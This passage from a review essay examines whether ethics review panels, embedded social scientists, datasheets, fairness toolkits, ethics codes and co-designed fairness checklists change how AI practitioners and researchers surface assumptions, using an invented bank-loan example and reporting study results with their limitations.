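| From whose point of view? | Judges need scores they can interpret, and defendants want few mistaken high-risk ratings |
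| What violates it? | Some people objected to rating a person by a fixed set of features instead of judging the individual case |
| Which system should be fair? | Both sides examined the scores, while other researchers examined what judges do with them |

The last question would probably help a technical team most. The sociologist Angèle Christin found that some probation officers changed the information they entered into risk tools until they got the score they considered right. A researcher who tests only the formula will miss this, because the officers have already altered its inputs.

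Every question in Mulligan and colleagues' tool concerns fairness, whereas the standard Toolbox questionnaire covers research in general. They tried the tool on a dispute whose outlines they already knew and do not report a trial with a working team, so their paper cannot show whether the questions would reveal an assumption that nobody had noticed. They recommend using the tool early in a project, and one of them hoped to use it in pilot programmes for risk assessment in 16 California counties.

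### Four positions for an outsider

A philosopher or social scientist can advise a team, review its plans, write with it or work inside it. These arrangements differ in how early that person gets involved and what happens if the team disagrees with them.

| Position | When the outsider enters | What power the outsider has |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Whenever the team asks | Can persuade, but the team is free to ignore the advice |
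| Reviewer | At a fixed point, such as before funding or publication | Can delay the work, and may be able to block it |
| Co-author | At the start, or sometimes only when writing begins | Can shape the argument and refuse to sign the paper |
| Embedded researcher | Early, and then for weeks or years | Can influence everyday decisions, but usually has no veto |

Reviewers' power over a paper is of limited use if it comes late. As *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) notes, the NeurIPS conference accepted several papers conditionally and rejected one on ethical grounds in 2021, but the authors had already finished their research.

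A co-author who joins at the start can affect the basic design. Willem, Fritzsche and colleagues (2024), in *Embedded Ethics in Practice*, describe a team of two software engineers, an ethicist and a doctor who built an algorithm to help with moral dilemmas in hospitals. The team looked for considerations the software might omit. Judging a treatment only by the extra years of life it might bring would assume that nothing else about those years mattered, so the team argued that the software should also consider the patient's quality of life after treatment.

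### Review before funding

American universities already have boards that review research ethics, but these boards protect the people who take part in a study. Federal rules tell them not to consider the possible long-range effects of applying the results. Much AI research has no human participants and so escapes their review altogether. In 2020, a group at Stanford University started the Ethics and Society Review to fill this gap for AI projects seeking grants from one of the university's institutes. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the procedure:

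1. Researchers attach a statement to their grant proposal, usually about a page long. They describe the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They then state principles for reducing those risks and explain how their design follows them.
2. The institute judges the proposals on merit and passes on the ones it wants to fund.
3. At least two members of a faculty panel read each proposal. One knows the general field and the other brings a different perspective. Members have come from computer science, medicine, philosophy, anthropology, sociology and other departments. They write comments and rate their concern from 1 to 5.
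4. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals and asks some researchers to respond. The exchange can go through several rounds.
5. The panel makes a recommendation, and the institute takes the final decision. It releases no money until the process is complete.

The organisers later added the second half of the statement, a plan for dealing with the risks, because researchers had been naming risks and then arguing that they were unlikely.

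In one case, six faculty members wanted to build AI tutors. The panel pointed out that a tutor rewarded for keeping students engaged over the long term might concentrate on those who were likely to stay anyway and neglect those at high risk of dropping out, who often come from poorer families. The researchers replied that this problem was part of what they meant to study, and promised to work with experts on educational equity and to test the system with diverse groups.

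The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked the researchers on all six large projects and ten of the small ones to respond, and eventually supported all 41. On 26 of the 35 small projects, panel members raised a risk that the researchers had not mentioned. This is good evidence that outsiders add to what researchers write down by themselves, but weaker evidence that the panel found hidden assumptions, since a researcher may have known about a risk and left it out of a one-page statement.

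Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey. All were willing to go through the process again, although 37 per cent of those whom the panel had not asked to respond would do so again only if required. Of all respondents, 58 per cent said the review had influenced their project's design. This figure is imprecise because there were so few answers. *Ethics Society Review*, a page from CASBS, the Stanford centre where several of the organisers work, gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 37 to 77 per cent.

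Follow-up interviews with 16 researchers support a more cautious conclusion. Four named a specific part of their project that they had changed. One team was considering reorganising its whole study around privacy. Six others expected the review to affect their work later, and one said the panel's comments came too late because the researchers already had the data.

Bernstein and colleagues did not measure the researchers' habits beforehand and had no comparison group. Some participants had chosen this grant programme because it included the review. The findings concern university researchers who use or develop AI, few of whom would call themselves fairness researchers.

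Stanford HAI's *Response NSF RFI Research Ethics* (2024), a letter from the organisers to the National Science Foundation, reports that the review had covered more than 160 proposals and over $67 million in funding by November 2024. In 80 per cent of the projects, someone raised bias in writing as a risk, whether or not any system was biased. The letter shows that a university can keep such a process going for years, but it contains no new measurement of whether the review changed the research.

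### Working inside the laboratory

Socio-technical integration research, or STIR, places a social scientist or humanities scholar in a laboratory, usually for 12 weeks. Smolka and Fisher explain in *Technology assessment in science and engineering* that the visitor observes everyday work and regularly discusses a current decision with one of the scientists. The visitor and scientist fill in a grid with the decision, the relevant considerations, the alternatives and the likely outcomes.

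In the invented bank example, the researcher might decide to predict whether applicants will repay within one year, mainly because the bank already has one-year records. If asked for alternatives, the researcher might suggest three years, and then realise that some applicants whom the model treats as defaulters would repay a longer loan.

STIR researchers track such a change in three stages. An influence first affects the work unnoticed, then the scientist becomes aware of it and finally may change something on purpose. *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration* uses the same scheme and lists implicit values and assumptions about society among the unnoticed influences. In the first STIR study, a nanotechnology researcher realized that an experimental catalyst posed contamination and disposal problems, and replaced it with a less harmful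 one.

Erik Fisher, who developed the method, then coordinated 30 such studies in 13 countries. In 93 per cent of them, laboratory researchers came to see their work differently, and in 66 per cent they changed a procedure or the direction of their research. The visitors could decide how much to use the grid. The table below is based on the percentages Fisher reports.

| Use of the grid to structure conversations | Studies | Studies that recorded a change in practice |
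|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 11 | 11 |
| Infrequent | 11 | 9 |
| None | 8 | 0 |

The grid may not have caused all of these changes. Scientists who were open to change may also have been more willing to fill it in with a visitor, and the visitors who documented the changes had usually also been trying to encourage reflection. Some of the benefits had little to do with society, such as a treatment process that became nearly 15 hours shorter. The laboratories worked in fields like nanotechnology, synthetic biology and neuroscience, so the result applies to fairness research only by analogy.

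STIR may also miss premises that never occur to anyone in the laboratory, because in its usual form visitors do not promote values of their own and the conversation covers whatever the scientists choose to discuss. Smolka and Fisher describe a second version in which visitors can introduce values themselves, but say that few published studies, if any, have been designed that way.

Embedded ethics gives outsiders a more active role, and its projects are closer to fairness research. Since 2019, Willem and colleagues have used it in seven health-technology projects based at or involving the Technical University of Munich. Ethicists and social scientists attend team meetings, interview team members about what they take for granted, and help check data for bias.

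In a project on skin disease, their workshops shaped the limitations section of a joint paper. The team also published a model card, a short document describing a model's intended uses and performance. In another project, researchers tested a system that looks for abnormalities in chest X-rays. They found that the performance gap between men and women was larger among older patients than younger ones, which put older women at a particular disadvantage. Checking performance by sex and by age separately could have missed this.

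These are concrete changes to AI research, and some directly concern fairness. But the people who did the embedding selected the examples, and nobody ran similar projects without embedding for comparison. Many teams also could not afford the method, since Willem and colleagues recommend at least one full-time post for the whole project.

### When nobody has the job

In companies, ordinary staff often do the work of an embedded social scientist on top of their own jobs. In *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness*, Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) studied 23 practitioners from 17 companies through interviews and workshops, including data scientists, designers, product managers and subject experts. (The first author is not the Deng who wrote with Varzi.)

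Many participants did what the researchers call bridging. They taught colleagues about fairness, turned abstract guidelines into specific tasks and tried to reconcile different ways of evaluating a system. One machine-learning engineer used spare time to write material to help teammates learn about fairness. Participants were frustrated that such work often went unseen.

Where employers provided little time or money for fairness, practitioners "piggybacked" on what the company already did. They attached fairness questions to compulsory privacy assessments, or expressed problems as numbers because developers were used to quantitative targets. They worried that these tactics could compromise the work. All the participants had already worked on fairness with people in other roles, so the study describes how such practitioners cope but not how common they are.

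Some disagreements between disciplines are harder to resolve because they concern what counts as knowledge. Talbi and van Woerden (2025), in *Reflections on interdisciplinary research in practice*, distinguish things a discipline values for their own sake, such as truth, from things it values as a means to something else. They argue that discussion can often settle disagreements about the second kind. A statistician and an ethnographer studying the bank might agree on how many refused applicants to interview, since both care about the number only as a way to learn something.

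But suppose the statistician thinks that research should describe a reality independent of the observer, while the ethnographer thinks that researchers partly construct what they describe. Talbi and van Woerden believe that full integration is not achievable in that case. They suggest the more modest aim of having researchers keep their own discipline's standards and pass problems to each other. The ethnographer might discover that some refused applicants never apply for a loan again, and the statistician could then estimate how many.

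Talbi and van Woerden's main example is an interdisciplinary teaching project, unrelated to AI, that its participants considered a failure. One case can illustrate the argument but cannot show that such differences always prevent integration. Fairness teams may also need less agreement than the theory implies. For example, two people can agree that a bank's records wrongly list someone as a defaulter without sharing a theory of truth.

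### Objections to relying on outside experts

Experts disagree. Members of the Stanford panel differed over how readily to recommend rejection, and over whether weak research methods count as an ethical problem. Experts' training also gives them no authority to settle other people's values. A philosopher, for example, has no special right to decide how much privacy a borrower should give up for a fairer decision. One medical researcher complained that the Stanford review had not helped decide whether a project's benefits outweighed its harms.

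An expert can still be useful without answering that question. A philosopher can show that a conclusion depends on a premise even if other philosophers reject the premise, and Willem and colleagues say that judging the final balance will often be up to the project's stakeholders. This defence suits advisers better than reviewers, because a panel that can recommend against funding has to decide whether a plan is good enough. Stanford's arrangement reduces this problem by letting the institute make the final decision, but the institute is not neutral about values either.

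Outside experts may also take the place of the people a system affects. The Stanford panel was made up of faculty, and Bernstein and colleagues call the absence of community representatives an obvious limitation. By 2024, the review was flagging the exclusion of affected communities in 26 per cent of projects. *Ethics as attention to context* warns AI ethicists about the "privilege hazard", the risk that people in privileged positions fail to notice injustice. For example, a sociology professor who knows a great deal about poverty may still not guess what an applicant refused by a bank finds most unfair about it.

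Experts can reduce this problem by involving other people. In a Munich project on care robots, social scientists held group discussions with nursing students, who suggested uses the research team had not considered. But nursing students are not the older patients the robots would look after. Smolka and Fisher add that researchers sometimes recognise outsiders' knowledge only when it fits an academic framework or the interests of a powerful company. Inviting affected people helps most if they can question the project's aim as well as comment on its details.

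A third worry is that outsiders lend a project respectability without changing it. Weinberg's survey includes the charge of "ethics washing", and *The Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care and Social Services* mentions critics who accuse companies of setting up AI ethics boards while continuing unethical practices. A sceptic could point out that the Stanford panel approved every proposal in its first year. One was for technology that senses workers' stress, which an oppressive employer could use for surveillance. The panel accepted the researchers' promise to explain the design's privacy protections in all their papers. The promise may influence other engineers, but it wouldn't stop an employer from buying a version without the protections.

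The review may be useful even though the panel approved every project, because it is meant to improve projects, with rejection as a last resort. The tutoring team, for example, made specific commitments. The review's value depends on whether researchers keep such commitments, and outsiders could judge this better if each project published what the panel asked for, what the team changed and what it refused to change.

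Finally, once an expert joins the team, technical researchers may treat ethics as that person's job and stop looking for ethical problems themselves. Willem and colleagues report that their technical colleagues often wanted the embedded researchers to judge the ethics of their work for them, much as an external board would.

Stanford's procedure guards against this by making researchers write the first statement themselves. One engineer said the team had spent two hours thinking of harmful uses because it didn't want the panel to catch it missing something obvious. STIR leaves every decision with the laboratory. Smolka and Fisher describe a study in which biotechnology researchers in industry at first didn't see social considerations as their professional responsibility, but came to see them as "part of the job" after regular conversations with the visitor.

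## Do datasheets, toolkits and ethics codes change behaviour in controlled studies?

A document or software tool costs much less than a twelve-week visitor to a laboratory. It is also easier to test, because researchers can give it to some people and not others, then compare what they do. The few experiments of this kind have mostly recruited engineers, data scientists, software developers and students, and none set out to study academic fairness researchers.

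Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, separates three things an aid might improve: noticing that a technical task raises an ethical problem, understanding the problem, and deciding what to do about it. An aid can improve one without changing the others. For example, an engineer might notice that a dataset contains few women but misjudge why that matters or fail to persuade a manager to fix it.

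### What a datasheet asks

A datasheet is a document in which the makers of a dataset answer set questions about how and why they made it and how others should use it. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, took the idea from electronics, where components come with a sheet describing their characteristics and recommended uses. They wanted datasheets to help people choose suitable data and to prompt dataset creators to reflect on "any underlying assumptions". They therefore recommend that creators read all the questions before collecting any data, while the plan is still easy to change.

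The questions cover a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, cleaning, uses, distribution and maintenance. The table shortens a few of them and adds invented answers about the bank's loan records.

| Question | What the bank's answer might reveal |
|---|---|
| For what purpose did you create the dataset? | The bank kept the records to chase late payments, not to predict who would repay |
| Is it a sample from a larger set, and is it representative? | It covers only the applicants whom the bank approved |
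| Is any information missing? | Many self-employed borrowers have no income figure |
| How did you acquire and check the data? | Branch staff decided who counted as a defaulter, and nobody checked |
| Did the people in it consent to this use? | Borrowers agreed to a credit check and nothing more |
| Are there tasks for which nobody should use it? | Predicting repayment of longer loans, which the bank has never offered |

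Gebru and colleagues worded the datasheet questions to discourage yes-or-no answers and say that the questions are not a checklist. They also oppose automating the answers, because dataset creators would then lose the chance to reflect. A good datasheet may contain enough information to show that a dataset lacks construct validity, but they do not offer a datasheet as proof of validity.

Whether a datasheet reveals an assumption depends largely on who fills it in. A bank employee who had never thought about refused applicants could describe the bank's records as a complete list of borrowers. The description would be true, but a reader could still miss the assumption that borrowers resemble applicants.

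### Noticing a problem

Boyd tested whether datasheets help the people who read them. All 23 participants worked with machine learning in some way, though eight were students. They received a fictional assignment from a chain of jewellery shops, which wanted software to detect faces in its security footage and later to recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. They also received a sample of the training data, 171 photographs that Boyd had chosen so that 71 per cent showed men and 89 per cent showed people who appeared to be white.

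Eleven randomly chosen participants also got a datasheet. Everyone spent about 25 minutes examining the material and planning an approach while thinking aloud. They then answered interview questions that gradually became more direct, ending with whether they had noticed any ethical or legal issues.

| When participants first mentioned an ethical issue | With a datasheet (11) | Without a datasheet (12) |
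|---|---|---|
| While working, without a prompt | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
| In answer to the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

Of the participants with a datasheet, 64 per cent raised an issue unprompted, compared with 33 per cent of those without one. Boyd concludes that engineers with datasheets noticed ethical issues earlier and more often. "Earlier" refers to the stages in the table. Boyd did not trust the timings in minutes, because some participants seemed to recognise a problem gradually.

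The sample is too small to support this conclusion by itself. Boyd reports no significance test, but Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, gives a p-value of 0.22 for the difference in unprompted mentions. If datasheets had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five.

The recordings make the effect more believable. Four of the seven first raised an issue while reading the datasheet, and the other three while looking at the assignment or the photographs. One of the four, reading an answer about confidentiality, worried that people in the photographs would not have expected the images to be used this way. Another participant joked through much of the datasheet ("do I care?"), then read that no one had analysed the impact on the people pictured and said, "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable".

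However, Boyd wrote this datasheet knowing what was wrong with the data. It acknowledged that the source of the photographs was heavily male and white, and that the people in them had not necessarily consented. The experiment therefore tested whether engineers react to a problem that someone has already disclosed, but a dataset's real creators might not know about the problem. Some evidence suggests that disclosure isn't always necessary, since three of the six moments of recognition that Boyd traced to the datasheet came while participants read technical details, such as how the creators had selected the images.

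Almost everyone could name an ethical issue by the end of the interview, including seven people who hadn't mentioned one until they were asked directly. Boyd raises the possibility that participants without a datasheet noticed the problems just as often but thought them irrelevant to the job. Boyd argues that a datasheet would still be useful if it showed engineers that such matters are relevant. In that case, it would change what engineers treat as part of the task more than what they know.

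A fairness toolkit, software that computes fairness metrics and applies methods to reduce measured unfairness, had a similar effect on beginners. In *☑ Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) interviewed 30 machine-learning practitioners while they worked on a modelling task. Twenty had already used one of two popular toolkits, Fairlearn or AI Fairness 360. The other ten had no practical experience with fairness. These ten first worked on predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, had a tutorial on one of the toolkits, and then worked on predicting how much people would use medical services.

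These ten participants did not readily consider fairness during the first task. After the tutorial, they discussed whether their models' outputs might be unfair, compared fairness metrics with one another and with accuracy, and suggested ways to reduce the problems. One said the demonstration had shown that "it's not only about the dataset, but there's bias everywhere".

It is unsurprising that people mentioned fairness straight after a lesson on it. No group did both tasks without the tutorial, so the change could also have come from practice or from the interviewer's questions. When asked whether the toolkit had changed their view of harms, one participant gave more credit to the discussion as a whole than to the toolkit.

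Balayn and colleagues found no evidence that toolkits made participants think more or less about harms unrelated to the distribution of a model's outputs, such as an objectionable purpose, poor conditions for the workers who label data, and the energy that models consume. In the second task, an insurance company wanted the predictions to help it set prices. A toolkit could compare the model's errors for men and women, but it would not help a practitioner decide whether people who need more care should pay more for it.

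### Understanding the problem

Practitioners can compute a metric without considering what it assumes. Balayn and colleagues found that some participants used the toolkits uncritically, applying every available metric regardless of its meaning and declaring a model satisfactory once it reached values they had often picked arbitrarily. Six of the ten newcomers did this, as did four of the nine people with moderate experience and two of the eleven with the most. One participant complained that fairness is "just a small checkbox" for many companies.

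A practitioner at the bank who did this might report that a model satisfied equal opportunity without asking whether the bank's records correctly identify who would repay. The software would have made it easier to assume that the records are correct, but would not have helped the practitioner notice that assumption.

More experienced practitioners were less prone to box-ticking, but this may be because people who think critically about fairness are more likely to keep working on it. How people had learned about fairness also seemed to matter. All ten participants who had discussed it with researchers or interdisciplinary teams judged metrics by the case at hand. Four others had taken ethics courses that introduced toolkits, but did not reflect on harms during the interview. Participants also began to think about their choice of metric when the interviewer asked what it would mean in a specific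 case. This is only an observation from interviews, but it suggests that a well-chosen question can help people reflect when a list of metrics does not.

Datasheets may support understanding, though Boyd's evidence is mostly descriptive. Participants who had a datasheet did most of their reasoning about ethical issues with it open on the screen. They used it to work out where the photographs came from, how they had been filtered and how they would differ from the shops' own footage. But only four people without a datasheet raised an ethical issue unprompted, and three of them explored it aloud. Those three spent between about three and a half and eight minutes on it, compared with an average of just under four minutes for everyone who explored an issue aloud. There is no sign that they thought less carefully, but three people are too few to tell.

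Participants who noticed the same imbalance in the photographs also disagreed about what a good dataset would look like. They proposed five different aims:

- Match the people who shop at, or live near, the jewellery stores.
- Include equal numbers from each group.
- Match the population of the United States.
- Match the population of criminals.
- Choose whatever mix makes the software about equally accurate for every group.

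These aims rest on different assumptions. Equal numbers need not produce equal accuracy, for instance, if the software is worse at telling some groups' faces apart. Matching the population of criminals would require knowing who commits crimes, but the available records mainly show whom the police have caught. A datasheet can report that 71 per cent of the photographs show men, but this doesn't establish what the figure should be.

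Participants also disagreed about which mistakes were worse. One who had a datasheet thought that missing a thief would be worse than flagging an innocent customer. One without a datasheet pointed out that a false alarm could bring the police into the shop and put a life at risk. People who had noticed ethical issues could still hold opposite normative assumptions, and the disagreement didn't depend on who had a datasheet.

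### Acting on it

Boyd could not conclude much about decisions, because participants made too few unprompted decisions to compare. Four people considered replacing the dataset, and all four had a datasheet. Knowing where the data came from may have given them the confidence to reject it. But a participant without a datasheet considered stopping the whole project, and nobody had to carry out a plan.

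Other researchers have examined the models that people build. *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) reports the largest of these experiments, with about 400 engineers. Around four-fifths attended a university machine-learning bootcamp, and the rest were freelancers. Each engineer wrote a program to predict people's mathematical ability from the kind of information found on a job application. The researchers then checked the program's predictions for 20,000 other people whose test scores they knew.

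They randomly assigned the engineers to four main groups. One group received representative data, and the other three received data from an unrepresentative sample of people. Of those three, one got no help, one got a plain reminder that algorithms can be biased, and one got the same reminder with a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for unrepresentative samples. The unrepresentative data posed a problem similar to that of the bank that knows only how its approved borrowers behaved, so the experiment tested whether people can act on a modelling assumption once someone has warned them about it.

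The reminder made the programs more accurate, mainly by making their predictions less erratic rather than by reducing bias. For example, if a program underestimates women's scores by 10 points on average, with some predictions much too low and others too high, an engineer could narrow that spread and still leave women's predicted scores 10 points too low on average.

Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias, but they may have been better programmers to begin with, so the paper may not explain all of the reduction. Most engineers did not follow its advice, and their programs turned out worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. Better data helped more than either the paper or the reminder, and about a third of its benefit came from engineers working harder when they had good data. The four-page published summary gives the direction of the paper's and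 the reminder's effects but not their sizes.

Cowgill and colleagues also found no evidence that women or members of minorities wrote less biased programs. But men's errors tended to resemble other men's errors more than they resembled women's, so averaging predictions from both sexes improved the result. This is some support for mixed teams, although the improvement came from combining finished predictions, not from discussing assumptions.

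Advice may work better when it appears as people make a decision. *JupyterLab in Retrograde* (Harrison, Bryson and colleagues, 2024) describes an extension for the programming environment JupyterLab that shows data scientists notifications about fairness as they write code. The researchers asked 51 data scientists to build a model that would approve or refuse loans. Some saw the notifications throughout, some only at the end and some not at all.

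Participants who saw the notifications throughout were far less likely than those who never did to use protected characteristics such as race as predictors. Their models' performance also differed less between racial groups. They were more likely to estimate missing values instead of deleting every incomplete record, a routine step that can rely on the assumption that people with incomplete records resemble everyone else. Participants without the tool did not calculate the main information in the notifications themselves, so they were unaware of the problems the tool flagged.

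A newer experiment gives exact figures, but its participants were not practitioners. Li and Toxtli-Hernández (2026), in *Eliciting Fairness via Micro-Ethics Embedded Interfaces for Machine Learning Workflows*, recruited Americans with at least some college education and gave them ten minutes to build the most accurate model they could from mortgage records, using a simple tool that required no programming. For a randomly chosen half, the tool displayed a warning if they selected race, gender or ethnicity as a variable. After training, it also showed them a chart of how the model's true positive rate differed between groups. Here, this rate is the share of applicants approved in the records whom the model would also approve. The averages below come from 17 people who used the tool with these features and 17 who used it without them.

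| Average result | Ordinary tool | Tool with warning and chart |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive variables in the final model (out of 3) | 2.35 | 1.12 |
| Largest gap in true positive rates between groups | 14.2 points | 4.7 points |
| Usability score (out of 100) | 72.1 | 68.0 |
| Participants' rating of their model's moral acceptability (out of 7) | 3.60 | 3.05 |

Only the first two differences are statistically significant. The effects are large, though Li and Toxtli-Hernández excluded 14 of their original 48 participants for failing attention checks or ignoring instructions. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the chart. Some participants may simply have treated the warning as an instruction and followed it.

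The mortgage records show which applicants lenders approved but not who would have repaid, so Cooper and Abrams's objection to learning from past decisions applies here. This comparison leaves out qualified people whom lenders refused. The tool led people to drop race from their models, but they could finish the task without questioning whether the lenders had decided fairly.

Ethics codes are less directly tied to particular choices of data or metric than datasheets and toolkits are. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. The participants were general software developers, not machine-learning specialists. All of them imagined joining a company as a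 lead developer. About half, chosen at random, were told that the company's culture was based on the code and saw a short version with a link to the full text. The rest were told only that the company had strong ethical standards.

Everyone then said how they would act in 11 situations, many of them adapted from questions that developers had posted online. In one, they could finish some work by taking data home on a personal hard drive or by staying late at the office. Five of the 49 professionals who had seen the ethics code chose to take the data home, compared with 6 of the 56 who had not. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in any of the situations, for students or professionals.

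This result is stronger evidence against a large effect than against a modest one. On a dilemma that divided professionals evenly, the researchers would have had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if the code shifted about 27 per cent of them, or more after correcting for the number of situations tested. On another question about intellectual property, 71 per cent of the professionals who had seen the code chose the same option, against 50 per cent of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. The control group had also heard that ethics mattered to the company, so the experiment measured what the code adds to such a statement.

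One of the situations resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's software cheated emissions tests. None of the 19 students who recognised the story said they would build such software, and their answers differed significantly from those of students who did not mention it. McNamara and colleagues suggest that well-known cases might influence developers more than an ethics code does. But they did not randomly assign knowledge of the scandal, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways.

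### Beyond a single session

Thinking aloud probably made some of Boyd's participants more reflective than they would be at work. Everyone in the study did it, so it cannot by itself explain the difference between the groups. But someone who has to keep talking while reading a datasheet will naturally comment on its contents, whereas an engineer working alone might only skim it. The timing may also have mattered, because the sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, when many participants would already have been thinking about race and policing.

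Participants in a study also have time set aside for the task. Ten of the eleven people with a datasheet opened it, although three exclaimed at its length and put it off until they had a question about the data. An engineer with a deadline might never go back to it. A warning that changes someone's first loan model may also have less effect on the fiftieth. These experiments mostly observed people for a single session, or for one assignment in the bootcamp, so we can't tell from them whether the effects last.

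The participants also had no employer who could overrule them in the set tasks. Several people told Balayn and colleagues that in their own jobs they could point out harms, but whoever had requested the model had the final say on using it. One recalled telling a manager at a job interview that a music service should recommend music worth listening to, and the manager replying that the company was all about revenue.

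Boyd's control group received no document about the data, so the experiment cannot show whether a datasheet works better than a single page containing the same facts. *Farsight* (2024) describes a test of a tool that helps people anticipate harms from the AI applications they are designing. This test is more demanding because it compares the tool with resources that developers already commonly use. All 42 participants came from one large technology company.

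None of these experiments tested a fairness checklist, not even the one that practitioners helped design. Experiments of any kind are rare in studies of how companies work.

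## Do companies that adopt checklists work differently?

A fairness checklist is a list of actions and questions about fairness for a team to work through while building a system. Suppose the invented bank gives one to its lending team. The team might fill it in (adoption), say it helped (reported usefulness), or do something it would not otherwise have done, such as offering longer loans to applicants it used to refuse (a changed decision). A team could fill in every item, praise the checklist and still build the same classifier. Nearly all the evidence from companies concerns adoption and reported usefulness, and the people studied are practitioners, not academic fairness researchers.

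### Building a checklist with practitioners

By 2020 several organisations had published checklists for ethical AI, but few had involved the people who were supposed to use them. Most consisted of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company had a process for assessing a product's risks. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) objected that this format makes a difficult judgement look like a simple compliance task. They also knew that pilots and surgeons had misused or ignored checklists designed without them, so they built a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, who worked on 37 products, services and consulting projects in fields such as health care, finance and advertising.

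The researchers began with 14 interviews about how practitioners handled fairness and what they would want from a checklist. Meanwhile, two of the researchers and some colleagues drafted a first version from existing checklists and earlier research. In 27 workshops, 38 practitioners went through the draft item by item. They stuck notes beside items they wanted to change, and coloured dots beside items their team would find especially easy or difficult. The researchers revised the draft after each of two rounds. In the second round they also showed participants storyboards in which a company used the checklist well or badly, and asked for reactions.

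Madaio and colleagues' *AI Fairness Checklist* has six stages, from the first idea for a system to its use by the public. The table paraphrases one item from each stage and adds an invented example.

| Stage | What the team has to do | What the bank's team might discuss |
|---|---|---|
| Envision | Consider whether the system should exist, and who would gain or lose power | Whether loan officers should go on making these decisions |
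| Define | List the assumptions made in turning the system's vision into datasets | Whether past borrowers resemble all applicants |
| Prototype | Test the system with varied users, even if it meets its fairness criteria | Whether refused applicants understand the reason |
| Build | Return to earlier items if the final data differ from the plan | What to do if many self-employed applicants have no income figure |
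| Launch | Set up ways to respond to complaints, and decide when to withdraw the system | Who can switch the classifier off |
| Evolve | Watch for affected groups that the team did not expect | Whether students have started to apply |

The item about datasets has a second prompt, to consider whether the assumptions are "sufficiently well justified". The same two prompts appear twice more in the Define stage, for the system's technical design and for its fairness criteria. A team that took all three items seriously would write down many of its modelling and measurement assumptions, and probably some normative ones, since it would have to defend its choice of fairness metric.

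However, these prompts cover only the assumptions a team makes while carrying out its vision. The bank's belief that it can only grant or refuse a loan is part of the vision. The team could question that belief at the Envision stage, which covers the system's purpose, its possible harms and the alternatives that affected people would prefer, but that stage has no item on assumptions. The checklist also leaves out the main step in Cooper's procedure, which is to work out what would follow if an assumption were false.

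Most stages of the checklist repeat the instruction to change the plan to reduce any harm or, if that isn't possible, to write down why and consider abandoning the project. The checklist sets no numerical thresholds. Its introduction warns that completing the items will not guarantee fairness and encourages teams to add, change or remove them.

### What practitioners wanted and feared

In the interviews and workshops, practitioners said that fairness work happened when a committed individual pushed for it. One engineer said that the team had no process, and that someone would occasionally spot a problem and talk it over with colleagues. A participant who often raised concerns felt like "the annoying squeaky wheel", and others worried that speaking up would hurt their careers.

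Participants liked the idea of a checklist mainly because it would make conversations about fairness official. One wanted the equivalent of the "big red button" in software security, which would let anyone halt a product without becoming known as a troublemaker. Another explained that when time runs short, teams first drop whatever is not part of their official process, however much they care about fairness.

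Participants also wanted to complete the items when a team already stops to review its work, such as at a design meeting or the final check before launch. They asked for templates with a worked example or two, and for the freedom to adapt the list to their product. Many thought none of this would matter unless senior managers made fairness a priority. One suggested sending a vice-president a quarterly report that rated each product manager green, yellow or red.

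That suggestion illustrates what other participants feared. A colour rating gives a manager a reason to complete the checklist, but an equally good reason to make the answers look better than they are. One participant said that companies already reward product managers for appearing to have done the right thing. Another recalled people's attitude to security checklists: "I could just check things off, and then I'm good!" (They were not good, the participant added.)

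Balayn and colleagues found that individual practitioners can treat a fairness toolkit as a box-ticking exercise even when no manager is watching. Inside a company, incentives also contribute to box-ticking. Madaio and colleagues tried to discourage it by using open instructions such as "scrutinize" instead of yes-or-no questions. This may help a team that wants to think about fairness but doesn't know where to start, though it is unlikely to help much if the team's bonuses depend on meeting a launch deadline.

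Some checklist items were hard even for willing teams to complete properly. Most participants thought they lacked the resources to consult the different groups a system would affect. Teams usually tracked a product's speed and revenue after launch, but not its fairness, even if they had assessed fairness beforehand. Madaio and colleagues kept these items in the hope of driving change within companies. However, a team that cannot consult borrowers, for example, may describe a conversation with the marketing department instead and treat the item as complete.

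The study's clearest example of a changed decision concerns accessibility, meaning whether disabled people can use a product. One participant remembered that teams used to release products despite accessibility problems, but said that after the company introduced a checklist, "now they definitely block shipping". This is one person's memory, and it is usually easier to show that a blind person cannot use a website than that a lender is unfair. Still, it suggests that a checklist can affect a launch when the company has decided that a failed item justifies a delay.

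Madaio and colleagues did not test the fairness checklist's effects, but planned pilot studies with working teams as a next step. They recruited most participants through AI mailing lists, social media and personal contacts, so the sample probably has a larger share of people who care about fairness than a typical product team does.

### Fitting the checklist to a team

Four years later, a group that included three of the same researchers studied what it takes to put the checklist to use (Madaio, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*). They interviewed 13 practitioners from seven organisations. Only three had already used this checklist: a research manager in the public sector, and a product manager and a data scientist who both worked on health. A fourth had used a different ethics checklist. During an interview of about an hour, the rest explored how they might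 adapt this checklist by editing its items while thinking aloud and sketching how their team would use them. Much of the study therefore describes what people expected to do.

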